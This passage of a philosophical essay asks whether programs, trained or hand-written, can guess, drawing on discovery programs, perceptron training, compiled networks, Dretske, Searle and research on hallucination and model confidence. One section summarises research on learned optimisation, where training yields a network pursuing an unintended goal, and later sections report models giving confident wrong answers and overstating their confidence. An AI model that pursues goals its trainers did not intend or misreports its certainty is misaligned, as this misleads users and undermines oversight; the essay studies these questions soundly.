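D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states.

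Hempel could accept this result. He had allowed that mechanical procedures can find a formula in simple cases, such as how the length of a copper rod varies with temperature, because someone has already assumed that the length depends on the temperature. BACON's users likewise gave it the planets' distances and times rather than, say, their colours. Graffiti also works with properties that people have chosen.

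AM is a harder case for Hempel, because "prime number" was not among the 115 concepts it started with. But AM could define primes using only those concepts, whereas nobody can define an atom in terms of readings on a balance. These programs therefore show that rules can produce a new hypothesis, but they do not refute Hempel's narrower claim about theories that introduce unobserved things. Language models that propose scientific hypotheses are a better test of that claim.

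These programs challenge Popper's position less than they seem to. He was not discussing machines, and he thought that science advances by making bold conjectures and trying to refute them, which is a fair description of AutoGraphForge. He denied that logic leads from the evidence to the right idea. Graffiti's rules don't do that either, because they led to the false formula as readily as to the true one. This fits Popper's view, but it doesn't help the view that a program following rules cannot guess, because Graffiti's output would be calculation rather than guessing if the rules guaranteed true formulas.

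Simon's distinction leaves room for an objection. The pattern in the four graphs was real, and the error came only from extending it to other graphs, so someone could object that Graffiti merely summarises its table and the reader supplies the words "for every graph". This is a reasonable reading of a program that only prints formulas, but it fits AutoGraphForge poorly. AutoGraphForge searches for counterexamples outside its table, which would be pointless if its formulas were only about the table. When it finds one, it drops the formula, as a person would who had meant the formula to hold generally.

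### Whose conjecture it is

A person still has to pick out the conjectures worth working on. Lenat chose which of AM's ideas to develop, and admitted that the best examples were fully developed only by people. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* (2024) explains that TxGraffiti ranks its conjectures and removes redundant ones, but relies on mathematicians to keep its list of known results up to date.

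How much credit a person deserves for picking out a good conjecture depends on how much sorting the program left to do. With 59 properties, there are 3,422 statements of the form "this property is never greater than that one". If a program printed them all and a mathematician found a deep truth among them, the mathematician would have done nearly all the work. Graffiti does much of the sorting, because it rejects formulas that fail on a stored graph or add nothing new. The person who chooses from the rest is more like an editor selecting poems, who makes a valuable contribution but does not write them.

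The author of the program has a stronger claim to its conjectures. Davila and colleagues say their four conjectures came from heuristics that mathematicians defined and from years of human dialogue, and they present the conjectures as collaborative work. Fajtlowicz likewise decided what makes a conjecture worth keeping, which is a large part of mathematical taste. But he did not thereby conjecture everything that passes his tests. He might have known at once that a formula Graffiti printed was false, and it would be odd to call a conjecture his if he disbelieved it.

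The programmer made no mistake when Graffiti produced the false formula about links, since anyone who writes such a program expects some of its conjectures to fail. A mathematician who reads the formula and thinks of the path of 5 hasn't made one either. So either the program guessed wrongly, or nobody did and the formula is just a false sentence. Someone who thinks a conjecture must express a belief will prefer the second description, because nothing in Graffiti looks much like believing. But that description would also fit a false formula printed at random, whereas Graffiti kept this one because it fitted all the evidence the program had and was stronger than the safe alternative.

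## The same program written by hand and produced by training

Lenat and Fajtlowicz wrote the rules that AM and Graffiti followed, whereas Samuel's program and AlphaGo got much of their behaviour from training. Some people who think that computers can't guess would make an exception for machines that learn. They apply their argument to an explicitly programmed machine, whose rules a person wrote, but not to a machine optimised toward a goal, whose rules an automatic process adjusted until they scored well on a set measure. This exception assumes that these are two kinds of machine, but they might instead be two ways to produce the same machine.

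### One unit, two histories

A single-unit network is enough to show that this can happen. The unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. It should compute AND, which means outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1.

A person can set the weights by hand in a few seconds. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, two inputs of 1 give a sum of 2, above the threshold, while a single 1 gives a sum of 1, below it.

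Training can also find working weights. The perceptron rule, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s, goes through the possible inputs in order and changes the unit only when its output is wrong. If the unit outputs 1 when it should output 0, the rule subtracts a fixed step from the weight of every input that was 1 and adds the step to the threshold. If the unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the rule does the opposite. Here the step is 0.5, and training starts with weights of 0 and 1.5 and a threshold of 1. The table leaves out the inputs the unit got right.

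| Correction | Inputs | Sum | Output | Right output | New weights | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.5 |

After the fifth correction the unit makes no more mistakes, and its weights and threshold are exactly the ones the person chose. Most starting points lead to different final values. If the weights and threshold all start at 0, the rule makes ten corrections and ends with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a threshold of 1, which also compute AND.

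Nobody who examined the finished unit could tell whether a person or the perceptron rule had set its weights. So for this unit, "explicitly programmed" and "optimised toward a goal" describe two ways of making the same machine.

The person who set the weights by hand worked out a method, whereas the trainer supplied only the right output for each pair of inputs and didn't need to know any method.

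The trainer didn't need all four pairs. The unit never got 0, 0 wrong, so leaving that pair out would have produced the same unit, and it would have given the right output for a pair it wasn't trained on. If the trainer had left out 1, 1 instead, training would have stopped after the first correction, with weights of 0 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, and the unit would have wrongly output 0 for 1, 1. In both cases the unit extends what it has learned to a new case with no guarantee of being right, much as someone guessing does. The hand-set unit gives the same output for 0, 0, but it isn't extending anything, because the person who set it had all four pairs in mind.

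### Compiling programs into weights

People can also write networks larger than a single unit by hand, with the help of a compiler. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes such a compiler for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A person writes a short program in a language called RASP. Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each operation could produce. It then translates each operation into a small piece of network, using a library of pieces that engineers designed by hand. Finally, it assigns the pieces to layers, joins them together and fills in the weights.

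One of the programs, written in four lines of RASP, sorts a list of numbers with no repeats. For each number, it counts how many numbers in the list are no bigger than it, including itself. In the list 30, 10, 20, the counts are 3, 1 and 2, so 30 goes third, 10 first and 20 second. In the compiled network, the first two layers do the counting and a later layer moves each number to its place.

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr so that researchers could test their tools for understanding networks on examples whose workings they already knew. They say that the compiled networks aren't necessarily realistic, but that training could in principle arrive at the same weights. They also froze the compiled weights of some networks and used gradient descent, the standard training method, to compress the networks' internal signals. The resulting networks ran an algorithm that a person had written, but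 stored its intermediate results in a way that training had determined.

Since 2026, language models have also been able to write weights. Researchers at MIT call this weight-space programming, as Ahmed (2026) explains in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. A general-purpose language model reads or writes another network's weights directly, guided by a description in words, without training that network. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated some of the MIT experiments in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the source code of a small version of the video game Breakout and asked for a network that could play it. Astra had to write all the weights in a single reply, without running any code. Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, while the MIT researchers' best trained network of the same design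 had scored 25. Goworek and colleagues suspect that the MIT network was poorly trained.

Astra's networks turned out to be ordinary programs in an unusual format. Goworek and colleagues asked two language models to translate one back into Python code by studying its weights, without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Two of the network's units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

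Networks that people or language models write usually look very different from trained ones. Astra's Breakout network used only about 4% of its weights, and some were as large as 1,000. A trained network of the same design used nearly all its weights, and none was as large as 9. Lehmann (2026) found in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* that when language models designed their own networks for a set of unpublished games, 93% of the numbers were exactly zero, and most of the others were small integers or powers of two. When Lehmann tried to improve written networks of a fixed design by training them, the first update destroyed most of their ability.

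The two methods also suit different tasks. Breakout has a simple winning strategy that someone can write down, but there is no similarly simple strategy for recognising handwritten digits. Astra's networks for digits were right about 50% of the time. A trained network was right 97% of the time, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave the right answer 82% of the time. Conversely, Lehmann cites a result that a small network can run the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, although networks of that size rarely learn to.

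So a network's history is good but not conclusive evidence of what it will be like inside. Some histories also don't fit neatly under either "written by hand" or "produced by training". A trained language model wrote the rules in Astra's Breakout network, and no automatic process adjusted them until they scored well. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on a compiler by Divyansh Agrawal that mixes the two by putting a working computer into the weights of an already trained language model.

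### Training as just more programming

Someone who thinks no computer can guess might use these results to argue that if a trained network can be the same machine as a hand-written one, training can't turn a machine that doesn't guess into one that does.

The training procedure is also an explicit program, since people wrote the perceptron rule and the computer carried it out exactly. But as with Turing's learning machine, those instructions cover only how to learn. If the training examples had given the correct outputs for OR, the same rule would have trained the unit to compute OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

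A trained network, like any other program, runs as a fixed series of instructions that turns an input into an output. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, finds that trained networks and ordinary programs hardly differ in how they run, but do differ in how people make them, understand them and prove them correct. With ordinary programs, even very large ones, we can usually find somebody who knows, or once knew, why a particular line is there. To explain a weight in a trained network, we would have to go back through all of its training.

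An exam candidate can follow a rule and still guess, so the fact that a program follows fixed instructions is a poor reason to deny that it guesses. Anyone who does accept that reason should apply it to trained and hand-written programs alike, because both follow fixed instructions.

Evolution offers another way to make the parity argument. Natural selection shaped human brains, and parents and teachers shaped them further, so nobody wrote their own rules from scratch. If having rules from elsewhere prevented guessing, people couldn't guess either. Evolution isn't a person and never gave anybody instructions, but nobody told the trained unit to use a threshold of 1.5 either, so this doesn't set people apart from trained machines. A person did choose what the unit should learn, while nobody chose what evolution selected for. That distinguishes training from evolution, but not from school,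 where other people choose what pupils learn.

### Being optimised and pursuing a goal

A machine that has been optimised toward a goal isn't necessarily trying to achieve it, though people often assume it is. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in a bottle very well because a designer considered various shapes and picked one that would, but the cap itself doesn't consider anything or pursue a goal.

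Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on a measure represented inside it. Because the definition concerns a system's internal workings, you can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it is an optimiser. By this definition the perceptron rule is an optimiser, because it searches for better weights, but the unit it produces is not. Most networks that label photographs aren't optimisers either. Training has made them accurate, but when they run they don't compare possible labels by how well each would serve some goal.

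A program can also pursue a goal without any training. A route planner that a person wrote line by line compares possible routes and picks the quickest. So whether a machine pursues a goal is a separate matter from how it came to exist:

| | Compares options by how well they serve a goal | Does not compare options in this way |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote its rules | Route planner | AND unit with hand-set weights |
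| Training produced its rules | Network that has learned to plan | AND unit after the perceptron rule |

Horowitz treats a guess as a choice made with the aim of choosing something true. The trained unit has been optimised to give right answers, but it makes no choice with that aim. Linnemann and Azhar's procedure for guessing Latif's law school is only a list of steps that people wrote, yet it compares possible answers by how probable and specific they are. If a guess needs an aim, the hand-written procedure is closer to guessing than the trained unit.

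When training does produce a network that pursues a goal, the goal may not be the one its trainers intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a program to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. A program that heads for doors and a program that heads for red things would score equally well in these mazes, so training could produce either. The two would behave differently only in a maze where the doors were blue and other objects were red. This weakens Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are always its programmer's or follow from them, because nobody intended the program to look for red things.

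Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar comparison with people. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but people pursue goals of their own, and some decide not to have children. The researchers offer the analogy mainly as an illustration and warn that it wouldn't survive close scrutiny. It still shows that a process without goals can produce creatures that have them.

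### Steps that nobody supplied

The best reason to think training matters is that it can produce a method nobody gave the machine or knew it would use. In a clear example published in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 60 and 70 should give 17. They trained it on the answers to 30% of the possible sums. The network soon memorized those but failed on the rest. After much more training, it began to get the others right.

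The researchers had to work backwards from the network's weights to discover that it was using trigonometry. It treated each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and added two numbers by combining their angles. The training examples contained only sums and their answers, and the people who wrote the training program had not suggested using circles.

The researchers now understand the network's method, but they did not devise it the way Lovelace devised her table for the Bernoulli numbers. So the premise that a computer does only what it is told is false for this network if "told" means given the steps it uses to answer.

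This still doesn't show that the network guesses, because once it has found the method, its answers are as reliable as long division. It also doesn't show that the positions on the circle mean numbers to the network, and not just to the people who study it.

### What learning might give a machine

In the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, learning could make that difference. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) starts from the idea that a signal carries information about a condition when its properties depend lawfully on that condition. A tree's rings carry information about its age, whether or not anybody counts them. Information of this kind can't be false, but beliefs can be, so Dretske needed to explain how something inside a creature could represent the world wrongly.

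His explanation was learning. Suppose a dog learns that a certain bell means food. A state in the dog's brain occurs when the bell rings, and because that state carries information about the bell, learning gives it the role of sending the dog to its bowl. If a telephone with a similar ring later triggers the same state, the dog has made a mistake, because the state is playing that role when no bell has rung.

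Dretske thought that a designed device is different. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms up, but it switches off the boiler because an engineer knew this and connected it accordingly. The bend means something to the engineer but not to the thermostat. Dretske told his fellow philosopher Daniel Dennett that we might build a machine that acquired meanings of its own through learning, but not one that had them from the moment it was made.

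If Dretske is right, there is a principled reason to make an exception for machines that learn. A guess has to be an answer about something, and it has to be capable of being wrong. A hand-written program's output might be about law schools only because its programmer interprets it that way, while a trained program's output could be about them without depending on anyone's interpretation.

Training alone is not enough to give weights a meaning, however. The AND unit would have ended up with the same weights if its inputs had stood for "has a ticket" and "has a passport", or for "it is cold" and "it is raining". Nothing in its training depended on tickets or weather, so it is hard to see how its weights could have come to mean either. A robot that learned to find its charger with a camera would be a better candidate for meaning. The camera's signals depend on where the charger is, and the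 robot would learn to use some of them because of that dependence.

Dennett rejected the contrast between meanings that belong to a system and meanings it borrows. In the 1980s he gave the example of an American vending machine that accepts quarters. Panama had coins of the same size, weight and metal, so the machine would also work there. Accepting a Panamanian coin would be a mistake in America, while in Panama the mistake would be accepting an American one. The machine is the same in both countries, so what counts as a mistake depends on what people use it for.

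Dretske could agree about vending machines, but Dennett then argued that people are in the same position. He imagined someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect them until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, so it forms plans its owner never thought of. Dennett reasoned that if the robot's thoughts have only borrowed meaning because its owner built it for a purpose, the same must be true of our thoughts, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes. He thought this showed that all meaning is borrowed, not that human thoughts are meaningless.

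The weak point in Dennett's argument is that natural selection has no purposes to pass on. He admitted that it has no foresight and represents nothing, and that treating genes as designers can seem outrageous. His opponents can say that a robot gets its meanings from a person who really has some, while people have no such source. Dennett can reply that selection still gives organs and brain states functions, so a heart can fail at its job even though nobody assigned it one.

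Dennett also questioned whether learning matters as much as Dretske claimed. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, yet the behaviour clearly has a purpose. Dretske accepted that his view rules out innate beliefs. Dennett also endorsed an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Dretske says that a state can be mistaken only once learning has given it a function, but learning has no definite end. If the dog responds to the telephone in its second week with the bell, it is unclear whether it has made a mistake or is still learning what to respond to.

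### Duplicates with different histories

The two AND units raise a problem for any theory that makes meaning depend on history. They have the same weights and will always give the same outputs for the same inputs. If only the trained unit could have states that meant something to it, then whether a unit could guess would depend on a difference in history that never affects what it does.

Philosophers call the human version Swampman, after a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a person. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains why he is an awkward case for theories that base meaning on evolution or learning. Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on these theories his thoughts are about nothing. Yet he talks just as the original person would. If someone asked him who would win an election and he said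 "the mayor, probably", most people would say he had guessed.

Someone who thinks history matters here can reply that a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery, even if no bank could detect it. Perhaps Swampman's words are like the forged note and only seem to be about the mayor. This is consistent, but a banknote's value depends on an institution to which the note's origin matters. It is much less natural to think that whether someone is guessing right now depends on what happened years ago.

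The problem is less fanciful for computers, because people copy weights all the time. A trained network on a phone was usually trained elsewhere, and the phone received only the finished weights. Dretske's defenders would presumably say that the copy inherits its meanings, since the training produced its weights. But they would have to say that a network on another phone had no meanings at all if a programmer had happened to type in the same weights without knowing about the original, even though nobody using the two phones could notice a difference.

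### A machine told every answer

Identical programs with different origins suggest that what a machine does matters more than how it was made. But sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, as the philosopher Ned Block showed in 1981 with an imaginary machine. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block said it would have the intelligence of a toaster.

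Nobody could build this machine. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible strings of just 100 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Most of the strings are nonsense, but far too many sensible ones would remain. Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, because he wanted to show that intelligence depends partly on how a thing produces its behaviour.

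The argument from being told is most convincing for this machine. If someone asks it where Latif will go and it prints "probably Yale", a programmer has already considered that question and written that answer. The programmer may have guessed, but the machine only repeats the guess, like the pupil who repeats "Canberra". Its output can still be wrong, so an output that can be wrong is not necessarily a guess.

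In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands something to the extent that it has a compact internal model of real patterns and can use it to make reliable predictions. On this account, a system that has only memorised its examples understands nothing, because it has compressed nothing. For example, a table for sorting ten different numbers would need 3,628,800 rows, one for each possible order. The four-line program that Lindner and colleagues compiled does the same job using the fact that a number's place depends on how many numbers are no bigger than it.

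Whether a machine uses a table or a method doesn't depend on whether a person or training produced it. Freeborn discusses experiments in which large networks learned random labels perfectly, which they could do only by memorising them. Networks of the same design also did well on new examples when the labels followed a real pattern. Nanda's network went from memorising to using a method during a single training run. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes a model that consists entirely of a table, which a language model wrote line by line.

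Asking whether the machine had the answer stored is therefore a better way to tell if an output was a guess than asking whether the machine was trained. A trained network can repeat a memorised answer, and a hand-written program can work out an answer that none of its programmers knew.

### The Chinese room

Someone could accept that a machine has a method nobody gave it and still say that it understands nothing. The best-known argument for this is John Searle's, from 1980. He imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook in English while people outside passed in questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. He used the rulebook to match the symbols he received with symbols to send back, going only by their shapes. His replies were so good that the people outside thought they were talking to a Chinese speaker, yet he would not have understood any of the Chinese. Since he was doing everything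 that a computer running the program would do, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

The usual answer, called the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system, with its rulebook and paper, may understand Chinese. No single neuron understands English either. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know what the symbols meant.

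Block thought this response failed. If Searle memorised the rules, his body might contain two systems, one that understood English and another that understood Chinese, with the English speaker unaware of what the other understood. Searle found it absurd that he could contain a Chinese speaker without knowing it. But his ignorance is weak evidence, because the systems reply attributes understanding of Chinese to the whole system, not to him. The reply shows only that the system might understand Chinese even though Searle doesn't, which is less than some of its supporters want. It gives no positive reason to think that the system does understand.

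The argument applies equally to trained programs. The rulebook could contain a trained network's weights, with instructions for multiplying and adding them, and Searle could follow these without learning what any of the numbers stood for. If each non-zero weight took him five seconds, he would need about 68 minutes to work out one move using one of the Breakout networks that Astra wrote, which has 815 such weights. A trained network of the same design, using all 20,486 of its weights, would take him about 28 hours, and he would understand Breakout no better than after the shorter calculation.

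Dretske's followers could reply that symbols get their meaning from what they came to indicate during learning, which Searle couldn't discover by looking at their shapes. Searle considered a related proposal, that the program should control a robot with cameras and limbs. He answered that the cameras would only send him more symbols. Which side is right depends on whether understanding has to be something Searle would notice from inside the room.

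Even if Searle's argument is sound, it shows only that running a program is not enough for understanding. To conclude that a program can't guess, we also have to assume that guessing requires understanding. D.B. didn't know what his answers were based on, but he understood the question, and many people will think that a guesser has to understand at least that much. If they and Searle are both right, running a program is never enough for guessing. But the reason would not be that the program was told what to do, because Searle's argument applies equally to a program that nobody wrote and that appeared by chance, like Swampman.

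## A language model asked something it does not know

The networks that play Breakout or add numbers have no way to signal uncertainty. A language model can print "I don't know" or "my guess is March", but it may also print a wrong answer with no warning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn.

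A person who gave three different dates would clearly be guessing, and also bluffing, because they had been asked to answer only if they knew. Nobody had told DeepSeek-V3 to name any of these dates. Whether it was guessing depends on what happened between the question and the answer.

### From probabilities to a date

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model's network takes all the text so far and calculates a score for every token that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a separate step picks one token, and the network starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the network gives 15 a probability of 0.05 as the day, and then gives June 0.10 as the month, the probability of 15 June is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or one in 200.

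The picking step usually has a setting called temperature. To apply a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a network gives just three months any chance of being somebody's month of birth:

| Month | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 50% | 65.8% | 100% |
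| June | 30% | 23.7% | 0% |
| January | 20% | 10.5% | 0% |

The network does exactly the same calculation in all three cases. Only the way the software picks from the result is different.

Picking an answer at random doesn't make it a guess. If someone asks what month Albert Einstein was born in and the network gives March a probability of 99.9%, the software may still pick the answer at random, but the model is recalling a fact that appears many times in its training text. About once in a thousand attempts it would name another month, which would be more like a slip of the tongue than a guess.

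A model that always picks the most likely word can also be guessing. In the last column, it would answer "March" every time, even though half of the probability was on other months. It would be guessing by a fixed rule, like the exam candidate who always picks the longest remaining answer. Someone who saw only the answers might mistake the repetition for knowledge. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates at least showed that it was uncertain.

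These probabilities are not simply degrees of confidence about the world, because they also depend on wording. A network may divide its probability between starting with "March" and with "In March", although the two answers agree. Asking for a fixed format removes most of this problem. A sceptic can also say that 50% is the chance that the word "March" comes next, not the chance that somebody was born in March. Kalai and colleagues play down the fact that models work by autocompletion, because human speakers also produce one word at a time. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that writing word by word rules out thought, but it doesn't establish that the probabilities are about birthdays. To establish that, we need to know whether the probabilities are related to how often the answers are right.

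### Why models answer anyway

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a network learns to predict a huge collection of text. Birthdays are hard to learn this way because they follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's.

To estimate how often this will cause errors, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised for another purpose. In any large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. A pretrained model whose probabilities fit its training text should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contained no mistakes.

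A model can also get a question wrong when it has the information it needs. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The right answer is 1, but the network receives the word in chunks of several letters, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right, though reasoning would not have helped with the birthday.

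Kalai and colleagues point out that errors are not inevitable. A program with a list of stored answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong, but it would also never guess. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers, so it is puzzling that confident ones survive.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering is worth 0.6 points on average and abstaining is worth 0. Even a date picked at random is worth 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always answers will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance.

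A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and the chance of being right is p, then

value of answering = p − (1 − p) × L

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, a model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it is better to abstain. For a penalty of L, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L).

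| Penalty for an error | Value of answering at 60% | Value of abstaining | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 0 | 90% |

Some school examinations have used penalties like these, but tests for language models rarely do. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

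*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, tests how this affects a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The researchers tried this with four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. They first marked the answers in the usual way. They then used a scheme equivalent to a penalty of 1, which they explained to the models in advance.

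| Model | Share right | Share right with the check | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's score under the usual marking and raised it under the penalty. A developer who wanted a high place in the usual rankings would therefore have a reason not to use the check.

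The models abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but still not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

The grading argument explains why training favours models that answer when they are unsure. Developers reward a model for scoring well, but they don't tell it the date. This doesn't settle whether the model is guessing, because the usual marking would also favour a program that printed random dates over one that printed nothing, and few people would say the random program had guessed anybody's birthday. We also need to know whether anything inside the model distinguishes a date it has learned from one it is making up.

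### Recalling and guessing inside the network

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which they give a 70% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. So a network trained only to predict text can give its answers probabilities that match how often they are right. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge, however. A model asked for people's birthdays would be almost perfectly calibrated if it gave every day of the year a probability of 1/365 for each person, but it would be no help in finding anyone's birthday.

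*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, examines how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles known and unknown names. It describes patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and the connections between them. One group of connections is active by default and makes the model say that it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions somebody well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a pattern for known names suppresses this default and the model answers. When the researchers asked which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, nothing suppressed the default, and the model declined to answer.

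The researchers then artificially activated the known-answer pattern while asking the model about Batkin, and it said quite consistently that he plays chess. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the pattern changed whether the model answered.

The signal seems to track whether the name is familiar, not whether the model knows the particular fact. Anthropic found that the default can wrongly switch off when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Kalai's name appears on many research papers, while his birthday presumably appears almost nowhere, so such a signal could easily mislead a model about it. People make a similar mistake when a familiar name makes them feel sure they know what its owner did. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the network does, even on short questions, so other signals may be involved.

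Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) give more detailed evidence in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. They gave 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which got 63.7% right, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer it chose. These raw probabilities were much too extreme, so the researchers corrected them with a temperature of 4.1, fitted on other questions. The correction would reduce a probability of 99% to about 57% if the other three answers split the remaining 1% equally.

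Next, the researchers asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. Its corrected confidence from the first round predicted whether it would abstain much better than the question's difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer and to abstain. The researchers measured this confidence before offering the option to abstain, so it can't have been a by-product of the decision. GPT-4o did not use its confidence especially well, though, since even after abstaining on more than half of the questions, it got only 69.1% of the rest right.

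In the third experiment, the researchers changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal activity they could alter. They averaged its activity over 25 questions on which it was confident and over 25 on which it was not, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions made it more confident, and subtracting it made it less confident. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions when its activity was unaltered, on 66.5% with the largest subtraction, and on 7.0% with the largest addition.

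The researchers defined a confident answer partly by how little probability Gemma gave to abstaining, so they may have pushed it towards or away from abstaining as well as changing its confidence in the other four options. The GPT-4o result doesn't have this problem, but it is only a correlation. Together, the two results make a good case that something in these models works as confidence does in people, by affecting whether they commit to an answer. This finding doesn't hold for every model in every setting. Kumaran and colleagues left out a Llama model because it abstained on only 4% of questions, and in a further experiment Gemma hardly abstained until they reworded the instructions.

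Randomness had little to do with any of this. All but one of the models in the main experiments always gave their likeliest answer.

### Whether models can say that they are guessing

A model can have a signal of this kind and still report it badly. The blindsight patient D.B. underrated his own answers, but language models more often overrate theirs. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), when someone simply asks models with 3 to 9 billion weights for their confidence as a percentage, they give a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

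Several studies from 2026 conclude that language models have better information than they report. Researchers often look for it with a probe, a simple formula fitted to a network's internal activity to estimate some quantity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes recovered well-calibrated confidence from a model that forecasts events, while the probabilities it stated were distorted. The forecast was also largely settled before the model began writing out its reasoning. The paper concludes that overconfidence comes more from inaccurate self-report than from a lack of self-knowledge.

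"Self-knowledge" may be too generous a term. The rings of Dretske's tree carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't know how old it is. Similarly, researchers may be able to extract a model's confidence with a probe even if the model can't use it. The experiments in which researchers changed the signal and observed the effects therefore matter more than the probes alone.

The title of another study, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), makes a similarly strong claim about models that answer questions about pictures. The study compares the confidence each model states with the average probability it gave the tokens in its answer. In a pilot test, one of the models, SmolVLM, gave a readable confidence rating for at most one question in five, whichever of three prompts was used. This shows that the model has trouble following instructions,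 but reveals little about whether it can report doubt.

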